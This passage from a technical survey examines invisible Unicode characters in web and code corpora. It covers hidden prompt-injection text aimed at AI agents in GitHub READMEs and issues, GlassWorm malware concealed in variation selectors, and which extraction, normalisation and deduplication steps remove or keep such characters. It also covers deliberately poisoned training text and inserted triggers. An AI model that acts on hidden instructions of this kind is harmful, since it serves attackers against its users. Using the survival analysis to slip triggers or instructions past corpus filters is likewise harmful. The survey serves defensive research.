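It also skipped code blocks, the parts of a README that show sample code, so it would have missed any messages written there in tag characters. Nakibly and Babo's reason for skipping them is that GitHub displays code blocks exactly as written, so nothing in them is hidden. This is true of HTML comments, which appear there as ordinary text, but tag characters remain invisible.

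READMEs are mostly prose, and the study didn't examine program files, commit messages, or the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. The last omission matters because, as Nakibly and Babo mention, the company Pillar Security had already shown that invisible Unicode can hide instructions in such files.

The much larger part of the study covered 142.7 million issues (problem reports or requests), pull requests (proposed changes) and comments. Nakibly and Babo found 2,281 items with hidden text aimed at AI, including 43 attacks. But the detector extracted only HTML comments in this part, so the results don't measure invisible Unicode in these places.

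Nakibly and Babo argue that they missed little by this choice, because HTML comments carried the text in 105 of the 107 READMEs with findings. The argument is weaker for attacks, because 39 of the 43 were in issues, which anyone with an account can open. An outsider who expects a filter has more reason to use unusual characters than a maintainer editing the project's own README. One attacker posted the same request twice, the second time with its characters obfuscated.

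Attackers could also come to prefer invisible characters if more platforms filter out HTML comments. At least one platform already removes these comments before its coding agent reads an issue, and invisible characters would survive that filter.

### GlassWorm

In October 2025, researchers at Koi Security found malware in add-ons for the code editor Visual Studio Code. Attackers had published the add-ons on Open VSX, an independent marketplace. The malware, called GlassWorm, stole passwords and access tokens, then used them to infect more software.

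It hid part of its program in variation selectors. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so a long enough sequence can store any file. Endor Labs' *Invisible Threats and the Blind Spots of Security* describes a file with 6,492 invisible characters, which visible code decoded and ran. At four bytes each, the characters take up about 26 kilobytes. According to SecurityWeek, they look like blank lines or spaces to a programmer reviewing the file.

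iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions* reported seven infected add-ons on October 17, with more than 10,700 downloads. Endor Labs later put the total at more than 35,000 downloads. These numbers show how many copies people downloaded, but not how common such files are in public code. Koi Security found the malware because one add-on behaved abnormally, not by searching for unusual characters.

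Koi Security called Glassworm the first attack of its kind to use invisible Unicode characters, according to Techzine. But *Glassworm Is Back* (Makari, 2026) recounts that in March 2025 another security company, Aikido, found malicious packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, that hid code in invisible characters. Those packages used private use characters, code points that Unicode leaves for users to define. Like variation selectors, these are not format characters, so a search limited to format characters would miss both.

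In March 2026, Makari searched GitHub for the visible code that decodes the hidden program and found at least 151 matching repositories. The attackers appear to have compromised them between March 3 and 9. Makari also found the technique in two npm packages and one Visual Studio Code add-on. Aikido sells software that detects such malware, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem, but anyone could run a similar search.

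The figure of 151 is probably too low, because many affected repositories had already disappeared. A search for the decoder would also miss versions that did the same job with different code. On the other hand, Makari doesn't say whether any matches were copies that researchers had kept for study.

Other reports from the same month gave larger numbers. OpenSourceMalware's *glassworm invades github npm open vsx and vs code* links the 151 repositories to 72 Open VSX add-ons and hundreds of Python repositories, partly through a shared address on the Solana blockchain. The shared address suggests that the same group was responsible, but it doesn't show that all the add-ons and Python repositories contained invisible characters, so they can't be added to the 151.

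Nakibly and Babo downloaded their READMEs three months after the March attacks. They found almost nothing in them, but that result doesn't apply to code, because their study could not have detected hidden programs in JavaScript files. A training corpus copied between the attack and the clean-up could still contain the infected files. Makari found that the attackers had surrounded the hidden code with realistic changes, such as small bug fixes and documentation updates, so a filter that checks only the visible code might well keep the infected files.

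### Code collections and package registries

The papers on three well-known releases of code data and models don't report how many invisible characters the data contain. *The Stack* (2022) introduces a three-terabyte collection of openly licensed code and warns that its developers did not fully scan it for malware. *StarCoder* (2023), which describes a model trained on part of that collection, reports that a malware detector on the hosting site Hugging Face flagged 654 files as unsafe, but not whether any of them used invisible characters. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) lists the cleaning steps for the collection's next version, none of which checks for such characters.

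All three appeared before the first known GlassWorm packages, so their data are unlikely to include that malware. The Stack may include some of the 2,096 files from the 2021 GitHub search, which were public about a year before its release. It may also include the demonstration files that Boucher and Anderson posted on GitHub. Searching The Stack for a fixed list of code points would show whether it contains either set of files.

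Rust's check of crates.io is the only known complete count for a package registry. The available figures for npm and Open VSX come from investigations of particular malware, so they show that attackers have used invisible characters there, but not how many harmless packages contain them.

### Warnings from code hosts, editors and compilers

Boucher and Anderson contacted 19 companies and organisations before publishing, and nine committed to releasing a fix. The table shows how several widely used tools responded to directional controls.

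| Tool | Response |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Shows a warning above the file and makes the controls visible |
| GitLab | Makes the controls and possible lookalike letters visible |
| Bitbucket | Highlights the controls and explains the risk |
| Visual Studio Code | Highlights the controls and possible lookalike letters by default |
| Emacs | Highlights suspected misuse |
| Rust compiler | Refuses by default to compile files that contain any of nine controls |
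| GCC (C and C++ compiler) | Warns about misuse by default |
| LLVM (compiler project) | Added checks to a separate code-checking tool, not to the compiler |
| Java | Made no change and left the problem to code editors |

A day after publication, Arnold (2021) noted on the oss-sec list that GitHub's banner appeared on many, but not all, of the demonstration files.

Programmers disagreed about whether compilers should check for these characters. Boucher and Anderson argue that they should, because a check in the compiler protects everyone who uses it. Opponents prefer that editors and separate tools do the checking. The blog post *On “Trojan Source” Attacks* (2021) also rejects the claims that the attack was new and that human reviewers cannot see it.

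The first warnings focused on directional controls, but GlassWorm used variation selectors, which Endor Labs found that common tools largely failed to reveal. In May 2025, five months before Koi Security discovered GlassWorm, GitHub (2025) had added a broader warning for files with hidden Unicode text, partly because AI systems may interpret such text differently from how it appears. The announcement doesn't list the characters that trigger the warning.

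Lookalike letters can also get past reviewers. In 2025, James Fuller, a contributor to the file-transfer program curl, replaced one letter in a web address with an identical-looking character as part of a larger clean-up. According to daniel.haxx.se's *detecting malicious unicode* (2025), none of the project's reviewers or automated checks caught the substitution. GitHub's comparison view marked the text as changed, but the old and new letters looked the same. GitHub later told the project it was working on a fix.

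A warning on GitHub's website doesn't change the file, so anyone who copies the repository for training also copies the invisible characters. Rust's rule can lead developers to change the code, for example by replacing a directional control they need with an escape sequence, a short code in visible characters that reviewers and language models can read.

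## What text extraction and cleaning remove

An invisible character on a web page reaches a model only if every program that processes the text keeps it. A short test string makes these programs easy to compare. It looks like the word "data" on screen but has eight code points and 18 bytes, while the plain word has four of each.

| Order | Code point | Character | General category |
|---|---|---|---|
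| 1 | U+0064 | Latin d | Letter |
| 2 | U+0430 | Cyrillic а | Letter |
| 3 | U+200B | Zero-width space | Format (Cf) |
| 4 | U+0074 | Latin t | Letter |
| 5 | U+FE0F | Variation selector | Nonspacing mark (Mn) |
| 6 | U+E0052 | Tag version of R | Format (Cf) |
| 7 | U+202E | Right-to-left override | Format (Cf) |
| 8 | U+0061 | Latin a | Letter |

The override reverses only the text after it, which here is a single letter, so the word looks normal.

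### Extraction with Trafilatura

Trafilatura is a free Python program that extracts the main text from web pages. Its cleaning function keeps only the characters that Python classes as printable or as spaces. Python treats control, format, private use and unassigned characters as unprintable, along with every kind of space except the ordinary one, but the function keeps those spaces too.

Trafilatura deletes the zero-width space, the tag character and the override because they are format characters. Despite its name, the zero-width space doesn't count as a space in Python. The variation selector stays because it is a nonspacing mark, which counts as printable in Python, and the Cyrillic letter stays too. The test string shrinks to five code points and eight bytes.

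Trafilatura also deletes format characters inside code samples, although it preserves the spacing there. It removes HTML comments earlier, when it first reads the page. These comments held most of the hidden text that Nakibly and Babo found in READMEs.

An older release of Trafilatura has the same rule. When that release's own extraction rules find too little text, it may fall back on other methods, including a program called jusText. Trafilatura filters the plain-text output whichever method produced it, then applies NFC.

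The older Trafilatura code could let a few format characters into a corpus because it converts any remaining HTML character codes into characters after filtering. Some websites mistakenly encode their text twice, so the code for a zero-width space is still ordinary visible text when the filter runs and becomes the invisible character only afterwards.

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) reports that Trafilatura was used to extract the text for both FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb2. Developers still train models on this text. For example, *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on the German, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish portions of FineWeb2.

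Xu's counting for FineFreq did not remove format characters, but extraction had probably removed nearly all of them already. The Persian table should therefore contain very few non-joiners, however many the original pages had. A high count would mean that many non-joiners got past the filter. This problem doesn't affect the counts for variation selectors.

The filter may also explain why Zhang, Tong and colleagues never saw the byte F3 alone when they ran samples of FineWeb and FineWeb2 through tokenisers. Trafilatura would have deleted the tag characters from those samples, including those in flag emoji, so their absence is weak evidence of how common tag characters are on the web.

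### Other extractors

Corpora made with other extractors may have kept more. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the processing steps of several public corpora. It extracted text with Trafilatura for FineWeb and Resiliparse for DCLM-baseline (another English web corpus), and used the full page text for C4.

The choice of extractor can determine whether any text is extracted from a page. Iocaine is a tool that traps AI crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, which contain titles, links and strings of words but no article. In tests on these pages, the median page yielded no text with Trafilatura, 1,050 characters with Resiliparse and 1,277 with the full-page method. Likewise, one extractor could remove an invisible character in a menu or footer while another keeps it, even if neither has a rule for such characters.

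Nobody appears to have published a test of how Resiliparse, jusText on its own, or the extractor behind Common Crawl's plain-text files handles invisible characters. An extractor without a rule for format characters would leave all eight code points of the test string in the text. Running the string through the version of each program used to build the corpus would quickly settle the question.

### Repair and normalisation

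Some projects repair the text after extraction. ftfy is a Python library that fixes garbled characters, such as those that appear when a program reads a file with the wrong encoding. It deletes a fixed list of characters, whereas Trafilatura deletes whole categories. According to ftfy's *“Fixer” functions*, the list includes most ASCII control characters, the byte order mark (U+FEFF) and six deprecated Arabic controls.

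ftfy deliberately leaves joiners, non-joiners, embeddings and overrides alone, because they affect how text looks. It also keeps tag characters, and its documentation gives the flag of Wales as the reason. The zero-width space, the isolates (U+2066 to U+2069) and the variation selectors are not on the list of characters to delete either. All eight code points of the test string should therefore survive.

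Text repair can also add invisible characters. ftfy converts named HTML codes into the characters they stand for, and HTML has names for the zero-width joiner, non-joiner and space. If a page displays one of these codes as text, as an HTML tutorial might, ftfy can replace the code with the invisible character.

By default, ftfy also applies NFC, which leaves the test string unchanged. NFKC leaves it unchanged too, although it would convert "data" written in fullwidth or mathematical letters into plain Latin letters. A corpus without decorative letters can therefore still contain Cyrillic lookalikes.

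A stronger operation, NFKC_Casefold, also converts text to lower case and deletes default-ignorable characters. It removes all four invisible characters from the test string but leaves the Cyrillic letter. The Unicode Consortium designed it for comparing identifiers, such as account names. In training text, it would lowercase every capital letter and delete every Persian non-joiner.

Only the Unicode Consortium's lookalike comparison restores the four Latin letters of "data", but it also turns "m" into "rn", so "sample" becomes "sarnple". This is harmless when software compares two strings and discards the result, but if it saves the output as training text, the text will contain these misspellings.

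### How much of a hidden mark survives

In *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how several such steps affect watermarks in 40 language varieties and 24 scripts. These watermarks are patterns added to a finished text to recognise it later. A secret key determines which characters to replace with lookalikes and where to insert zero-width characters. The study used translations of the same 1,012 sentences, so differences between languages reflect script and spelling.

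They measured how much information the marks could carry, in bits. If a character has k possible forms, choosing among them conveys log₂ k bits. Suppose the letter a could appear in Latin, Cyrillic, fullwidth or mathematical bold form. That gives

log₂ 4 = 2 bits

NFKC turns the fullwidth and bold forms into the Latin one. Two distinguishable forms remain, which gives

log₂ 2 = 1 bit

Half of the information survives. Nemecek and colleagues averaged such values over all the characters in a language, weighting each character by how often it occurs. Before any processing, English text could carry 7.09 bits per character, about two thirds of it in replaced characters and the rest in inserted ones.

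| Processing step | Average share of information that survives |
|---|---|
| NFC | 99% |
| Detecting mixed scripts and stripping the foreign characters | 93% |
| NFKC | 83% |
| Replacing lookalikes but keeping invisible characters | 68% |
| NFC and deleting zero-width characters | 51% |

The last row is the study's model of careless copying and pasting, which is close to what Trafilatura does. By that measure, roughly half of the average mark would survive Trafilatura, all of it in visible lookalikes. The true share is probably a little lower, because the study counts unusual spaces as lookalikes, and Trafilatura turns those in prose into ordinary spaces.

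The loss varies widely between scripts. Deleting zero-width characters removes 74% of Khmer's capacity but only 33% of Swahili's, because the Latin alphabet, which Swahili uses, has many lookalike characters and Khmer has few. After this step, a program that knows the key and has the original text can still recognise a mark in about 2 code points of English or Persian, but needs about 93 in Lao. A mark can therefore remain easy to detect even after a large loss of information.

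NFKC removed 96% of the pairs that Unicode treats as variants of each other, but kept 93% of the pairs from different scripts, such as the Latin and Cyrillic a. It missed some variants because the Python library that Nemecek and colleagues used had Unicode 14.0 tables, while their data came from Unicode 17.0. Of the 8,275 code points in their sets of lookalikes, 158 were newer than the library's tables. Trafilatura would delete those 158 if it ran on a version of Python with equally old tables, because those tables list them as unassigned.

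The researchers also combined the full lookalike replacement, which deletes invisible characters, with NFKC-style conversion and the replacement of special spaces with ordinary ones. This combination made the marks undetectable in all 40 varieties. They otherwise tested the steps one at a time, so the percentages don't show what a complete pipeline would leave. They did not insert tag characters or directional controls, and their totals exclude variation selectors.

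### Language identification and quality rules

The next steps in a typical pipeline accept or reject whole documents or lines, and don't usually change individual characters. The first is language identification. FineWeb accepts a page as English if a classifier gives it a score of at least 0.65. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language:

threshold = median score − standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9

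For example, a language with a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10 has a threshold of 0.85. The usual classifiers use short sequences of characters. One Cyrillic letter affects only a few of the thousands of sequences on an English page, so it is unlikely to change the outcome. A page with lookalikes in most of its words might be rejected or assigned to the wrong language.

Quality rules measure features such as word length, repetition and the share of lines that end in punctuation. FineWeb2 also requires at least two stop words, which are very common words such as "the" in English. After Trafilatura processes the test string, it still has letters and a normal length, so it should not make an otherwise ordinary page fail these rules. A page that used lookalike characters in every "the" and "of" could fail the stop-word rule, because those words would no longer match the list.

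Such mismatches also happen by accident. *Structural Stress and Learned Helplessness in Afghanistan* (2026) used keyword searches to analyse written accounts in Dari, the variety of Persian spoken in Afghanistan. The accounts mixed the Arabic and Persian versions of the letter kaf (U+0643 and U+06A9), as well as two versions of ya. The searches found no matches for six topics and gave no error message, although one of those topics, the closure of schools to girls and women, appeared in 442 accounts. Neither NFC nor NFKC merges these letters, so a list of stop words or blocked words can miss words in the same way.

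Deleting non-joiners may cause a similar problem. Penedo and colleagues compiled their stop words from reference texts such as Wikipedia. If a Persian stop word on the list contains a non-joiner, it will never match text from which Trafilatura has deleted that character. A page needs only two stop-word matches to pass, so this probably rejects few pages.

### Duplicate removal

Trafilatura deletes format characters before any exact comparison of pages, so copies that differ only in zero-width spaces become identical again, but copies that differ in variation selectors or lookalike characters remain different.

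FineWeb and FineWeb2 use a more tolerant method called MinHash. It splits each document into overlapping sequences of five words and estimates J, the share of all distinct sequences that two documents have in common. It calculates 112 values for each document, in 14 groups of eight. The chance that any one value agrees is J, and the documents count as duplicates if all eight values agree in at least one group. The probability of that is

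P = 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

A document of 500 words has 496 such sequences. Changing one word, even by an invisible character, alters up to five of them. If a copy has k altered words, spaced well apart, then

J = (496 − 5k) ÷ (496 + 5k)

| Altered words out of 500 | Similarity J | Chance of detecting the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | Nearly 100% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 95% |
| 20 | 0.66 | 42% |
| 40 | 0.43 | 1.5% |

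A single stray character makes almost no difference, but 20 altered words make the method more likely to miss the copy than to find it. If each copy carries enough different invisible marks, like those of Li and colleagues, several copies may stay in the corpus. The calculation assumes that the software doesn't delete the marks before comparing the words. Many programs simplify the text first, which would make detection more likely.

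FineWeb2 also repeats some documents after removing duplicates. Penedo and colleagues recorded how many copies each document originally had, and found that documents with a moderate number of copies passed the quality rules most often. They gave these documents a weight of up to ten, so a model may see them ten times. A model can therefore train on a character far more often than the character occurs in the files.

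### What happens to deliberately bad text

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested whether pipelines remove text that opponents of AI produce to interfere with training. Besides Iocaine, they studied another crawler trap, called Nepenthes, and Poison Fountain, a service that sends crawlers fluent text and code with deliberate errors. In August 2026, they collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and ran them through reproductions of four public pipelines: FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline for text, and StarCoder2 for code.

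In a manual check of 164 of the Poison Fountain code samples, 66.5% had errors, such as reversed conditions. StarCoder2's filters nevertheless kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Among the checked samples that passed, 65.2% had errors, so filtering barely changed the error rate. The filters remove near-duplicates, automatically generated files, markup, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits, but they don't test whether a program works.

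For text, the results depended heavily on page layout. Pages from one blogger's crawler trap had survived unusually well, so Zhang, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the page format, filled it with nonsense text that resembles ordinary prose, and changed one feature at a time.

| Page format | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt page | 91.9% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| No full stops at the ends of paragraphs | 16.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
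| Text split into shorter pieces | 0.3% | 17.9% | 4.4% |
| More symbols | 0.0% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| No stop words | 4.2% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| 60 links instead of 5 | 91.9% | 28.6% | 0.0% |

The words were nonsense in every version, but the full stops raised the share of pages that passed FineWeb's rules from 16.4% to 91.9%. C4 rejected about half of the rebuilt pages because its list of blocked words caught references to sexual selection. The text generator produced these references because the researchers had trained it on 19th-century scientific prose.

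Filters can also reject good text because of its form. FineWeb's rules kept 13.0% of Poison Fountain's text but only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation of similar length. One rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of the Poison Fountain removals, so a filter may remove bad text without detecting what is wrong with it.

The reproductions seem realistic, at least for FineWeb. The team searched two FineWeb crawls, with more than 443 million documents, and found one page from the Nepenthes maze. That page's crawl had 34 archived maze pages, and the reproduced filters keep 3.0% of such pages, so about one should have remained.

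None of these experiments tested invisible characters or lookalikes. The results still make it seem less likely that quality filters remove such characters by accident, because one invisible character changes the form of a page much less than missing full stops do. The team also tested film reviews in which earlier researchers had inserted a rare word as a trigger. The three text pipelines kept these reviews at the same rate as the clean ones. A test of the text's predictability rejected a few more altered reviews than clean ones, but the published pipelines don't include it.

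Even one invisible character might sometimes change the result of a form-based rule. If a zero-width space follows the last full stop in a paragraph, a program that checks only the final character won't find the full stop. Trafilatura prevents this in FineWeb by deleting the zero-width space first, but a pipeline whose extractor keeps the character could discard a good paragraph. Nobody has reported measuring how often this happens.

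Large amounts of hidden data may also cause a file to fail a filter. The GlassWorm file that Endor Labs described contained 6,492 invisible characters, none of which is a letter or digit. If a filter required a quarter of all characters to be letters or digits, the file would need at least 2,164 letters or digits to pass. A short file might therefore be rejected, while a long program with the same hidden data would be accepted.

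### The costs of deleting everything

The simplest policy is to delete every invisible character from every document. This doesn't require predicting how an attacker might use a particular character, and most English prose would lose only some emoji. It would also keep hidden instructions and triggers made of these characters out of the training data. However, it would leave lookalike characters in place and do more damage to text in other languages than to English text.

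*A Comprehensive Approach to Misspelling Correction with BERT and Levenshtein Distance* (2024) explains that leaving out a required non-joiner is a spelling mistake in formal Persian. It adds that language models can struggle with words containing non-joiners if they didn't see such words in training. FineWeb2's Persian text has probably lost most of these characters. A model that learned Persian only from this text would often see the misspelled forms and rarely, if ever, the correct ones.

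Users of the website software WordPress have reported problems both with keeping non-joiners in web addresses and with removing them. The user behzadian asked its developers in *Do not use ZWNJ and ZWJ in post name (slug and url)* to keep non-joiners out of addresses, where they look ugly. WordPress later began to delete them from addresses automatically. Another user, man4toman, then reported in *Automatic removal of "Zero-width non-joiner" in URL* that existing pages with a non-joiner in their address could no longer be found.

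Replacing each non-joiner with a space does less damage than deleting it, because the two parts of the word stay apart. *Structural Stress and Learned Helplessness in Afghanistan* recommends this for Dari, since 38% of the Dari responses contained at least one non-joiner. But a reader or a program would then treat the word as two words. The replacement may work better for a study that counts keywords than for a model meant to write correct Persian.

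South and Southeast Asian scripts are also sensitive to small changes. Many use a virama, a sign that removes a consonant's vowel and often joins it to the next consonant. *MADLAD-400* (2023) describes a multilingual corpus in which viramas had become detached from their letters. Its developers deleted unwanted spaces before the virama in text from 40 languages. They also converted many Burmese pages from Zawgyi, an old encoding that caused similar problems. They don't attribute this damage to missing joiners, but joiners affect the shape of letters in several of the same scripts, so deleting them carries a similar risk.

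Trafilatura changes the meaning of some emoji as well as their appearance. It splits family emoji into separate people and turns the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags.

In source code, an invisible character inside a quoted string may affect what the program does. Deleting it could break a program that processes Persian text or checks for invisible characters. Replacing it with a visible escape sequence preserves the program's behaviour if the cleaning software uses the correct syntax for each programming language.

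Once an extractor has deleted the tag characters, nobody can use the corpus to find out how many pages contained them or whether that number was rising. Developers could avoid this by recording how many characters they delete, by code point and website. These records would take little storage and would supply the counts that are missing for most corpora.

### Rules that depend on context

A more selective filter keeps invisible characters where they have a recognised purpose and removes them elsewhere. Parsitext, a small Persian text library, does this for the non-joiner. It keeps non-joiners between two Arabic or Persian letters and deletes those next to spaces or at the ends of words. It also removes extra non-joiners when several appear in a row. It doesn't restore missing ones, because working out where they belong would require analysing the structure of each word.

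Similar rules are possible for the other classes. A filter could keep joiners that belong to a known emoji sequence or to a script that needs them. It could keep tag characters only if they sit between a black flag and a cancel tag and the whole sequence forms a recognised flag. It could check variation selectors against the Unicode Consortium's lists of valid combinations. It could keep directional controls in paragraphs with right-to-left text if every opening control has a matching closing one.

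In the test string, these rules would delete the same four characters as the strictest policy. The zero-width space has no purpose inside an English word, the variation selector follows an ordinary t, the tag character is not part of a flag emoji, and the override has no closing control. The filter could mark the Cyrillic letter for review rather than replace it, because automatic replacement would damage words that legitimately mix scripts, as some Uzbek words do.

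Selective rules can still be abused, and they are harder to maintain because the lists change with each version of Unicode. Some Arabic letters never connect to the letter after them, so a non-joiner there makes little or no visible difference. parsitext would keep it, so someone could hide a pattern by choosing where to put such characters. Following the Consortium's stricter advice for identifiers, which allows a non-joiner only where it prevents a connection, would prevent most of this abuse. In ordinary prose, however, it would also delete non-joiners that Persian writers type out of habit.

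*Matina* (2025), a paper on a large Persian corpus, includes "removing non-standard Unicode characters" in its character-level processing. Such a rule could preserve Persian spelling or damage it throughout the corpus, depending on whether the zero-width non-joiner counts as standard. Publishing the exact list of code points would make this clear.

### Which tool removes which characters

The table shows how each tool treats the main classes when run alone with default settings. "Plain" means the tool replaces the character with an ordinary letter.

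| Character class | Trafilatura | ftfy | NFC | NFKC | NFKC_Casefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Joiner and non-joiner | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Byte order mark | Removed | Removed | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Directional overrides and isolates | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Tag characters | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept | Removed |
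| Variation selectors | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Fullwidth Latin letters | Kept | Plain | Kept | Plain | Plain, lower case |
| Mathematical letters | Kept | Kept | Kept | Plain | Plain, lower case |
| Cyrillic lookalikes | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept, lower case |

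## How the residue is tokenised and what models learn from it

A tokeniser splits text into numbered units, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. An invisible character left in a corpus may become a single token, several tokens or part of a longer token, which affects how easily a model can learn about it.

### Byte-pair encoding on a tag character

Nearly all current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), usually on UTF-8 bytes. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) explains how a tokeniser learns its vocabulary. The program splits a sample of text into word-like chunks, whose boundaries no token may cross, and starts with single bytes as tokens. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, merges the most frequent pair into a new token everywhere it occurs, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches the planned size. The tokeniser later applies these merges to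 new text in the order they were learned.

The England flag emoji contains six tag characters, which all begin with the bytes F3 A0 81 and differ only in the last byte. Within one flag, the pairs F3–A0 and A0–81 occur six times each, and no other pair occurs more than twice. On text full of these flags, BPE would therefore soon join the three shared bytes. The table shows how this affects the tag version of R, whose bytes are F3 A0 81 92.

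| Latest merge learned | Tokens for the tag version of R | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | F3, A0, 81, 92 | 4 |
| F3 with A0 | F3A0, 81, 92 | 3 |
| F3A0 with 81 | F3A081, 92 | 2 |
| F3A081 with 92 | F3A08192 | 1 |

The last merge requires many copies of the tag R itself. No flag contains that character, so a tokeniser whose training data had tag characters only in flags would always split it into at least two tokens.

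A byte-level tokeniser can represent any character, however rare. According to *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (2024), 256 bytes are enough to build all 154,998 characters in Unicode 16.0. GPT-4o has only 200,019 tokens for more than a million possible code points, but it can represent any Unicode string, according to *gptf 8 a tokenizer based character encoding*. One exception is the code model StarCoder2, whose vocabulary lacks the byte F1, as Land and Bartolo (2024) found in *Fishing for Magikarp*. Its tokeniser replaces that byte with the end-of-document marker. No character in current use needs F1, including tag characters, which start with F3.

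Older systems often worked with whole words and replaced any word outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, so one invisible character was enough to make a familiar word unknown. In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) inserted such characters into hateful tweets and sent the tweets to 12 commercial language services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Eleven gave worse results, eight of them much worse. In one test, Google Translate turned "I wanna kill you" into the Italian for "I love you".

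### One zero-width space inside a word

BPE splits the altered word into unfamiliar pieces that the model can still read. *ExpShield* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Its tokeniser encodes "language" as one token (16129), but a zero-width space after the first g produces four: "lang" (17204), the zero-width space (9525), "u" (84) and "age" (496). The model has to infer from the surrounding text that these pieces form a word it normally receives as a single token.

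Lookalike letters have a similar effect. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, three language models that use different tokenisers. All three tokenisers split words containing lookalikes into smaller pieces instead of marking them as unknown.

Some tokenisers rewrite the text before splitting it. If a tokeniser deletes format characters, "language" with a zero-width space becomes token 16129 again. If it applies only NFKC, the word still becomes four tokens. A rule inside the tokeniser changes both training text and users' prompts, whereas corpus cleaning changes only the training text. A model whose tokeniser deletes non-joiners therefore cannot learn correct Persian spelling, even from a corpus that preserves it.

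### Vocabularies as evidence about corpora

BPE merges the most frequent pair first, so a vocabulary preserves some information about the text it was built from. GPT-2 numbers its 256 single bytes from 0 to 255, then numbers the merged tokens in the order it learned them. The zero-width space is token 9525, which means it was produced by the 9,270th of 50,000 merges, before "language" without a leading space.

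The first two bytes of the zero-width space, E2 80, also begin curly quotation marks and dashes, so those characters contributed to the merge of these two bytes. The final merge, which added the third byte, happened only because the complete character was frequent. Hayase and colleagues estimate that the text used to train GPT-2's tokeniser was 99% English, so Thai and Khmer spelling is unlikely to explain most of these zero-width spaces. Web software and copying are more plausible sources.

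The position of the merge also limits how common the character can have been. The count of the most frequent pair never rises from one merge to the next, so the pair that formed the zero-width space was at most as common as the pair merged just before it and at least as common as the pair merged just after. Counting those two neighbouring pairs in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, would give a rough figure for the original, but nobody appears to have published such an estimate.

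Hayase and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate the proportions of languages and code in a tokeniser's training text. If αᵢ is the share of category i, and cᵢ(p) is how often pair p occurs in a sample of that category, the pair m chosen at each step must satisfy

Σ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ(p) for every other pair p

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a megabyte of English contains 900 cases of "t" followed by "h" and 10 of a semicolon followed by a line break, while a megabyte of code contains 100 and 600. If the tokeniser merged the semicolon pair first, the share x of code must satisfy

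600x + 10(1 − x) ≥ 100x + 900(1 − x)

so x is at least 0.64. Thousands of such inequalities together narrow the answer. In tests on known mixtures of five languages, the method's mean squared error was typically around 10⁻⁷, compared with about 0.04 for random guesses. For commercial tokenisers, it gave about 63% code for GPT-3.5 and 39% non-English text for GPT-4o.

Hayase and colleagues' method needs a sample of each category, and they estimated shares only for languages, code and types of source. Invisible characters would be harder to estimate because they affect few merges. Tokenisers also often train on a smaller sample than the model does, and sometimes on quite different text.

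Land and Bartolo found that the vocabulary of Command R, a model from their own company, Cohere, has several tokens in which invisible tag characters follow the flag emoji for England. They traced these tokens to an open-source program for extracting text from Wikipedia, which had converted images of flags into emoji. The program's developers released a correction that Land and Bartolo submitted, but Land and Bartolo warn that other models may have the same problem.

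So tag characters were frequent in that tokeniser's training text because the extraction software had put them there. Someone who saw only the vocabulary might have suspected hidden messages. A token's full contents help to identify its source. A token that includes the black flag points to emoji, whereas one that spelled a word such as "ignore" in tag characters would be much harder to explain innocently. A token with only the bytes F3 A0 would be ambiguous, because many variation selectors begin with the same two bytes.

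A merged token shows that a sequence occurred often, but not that many pages contained it, since the repetitions can also come from a single file. StarCoder2's developers published their tokeniser's training data, so Land and Bartolo could trace its strange tokens. Several long ones came from one document that repeated a string of dummy Latin to illustrate variable names. Tokens from Swiss German dialects came from one list of solutions to a word game. Similarly, the GlassWorm file with 6,492 invisible characters could contribute about as many F3–A0 pairs as 1,082 England flags.

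### Tokens that models hardly saw

A token can enter the vocabulary and then almost never appear in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo call such tokens under-trained. The best-known example, "SolidGoldMagikarp", is in GPT-2's vocabulary. GPT-J uses the same vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it can't reliably repeat the token.

To find these tokens, Land and Bartolo looked at each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. In many models, training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears, while a setting called weight decay steadily shrinks all the embeddings. Those of unseen tokens therefore end up close to zero. Some models share embeddings between input and output, which makes size a poor guide. For these, Land and Bartolo averaged the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, and measured how far each token's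 embedding e pointed away from that average u:

distance = 1 − (e · u) ÷ (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

A distance near zero suggests that the token is under-trained. The study then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that should make a model repeat the token, and counted a token as confirmed under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. For the open model OLMo, whose training data are public, the embedding measures correlated closely with how often each token appeared in that data. Testing the most suspicious 2% identified 175 of the 191 tokens found by testing the full vocabulary. In most models, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was severely under-trained.

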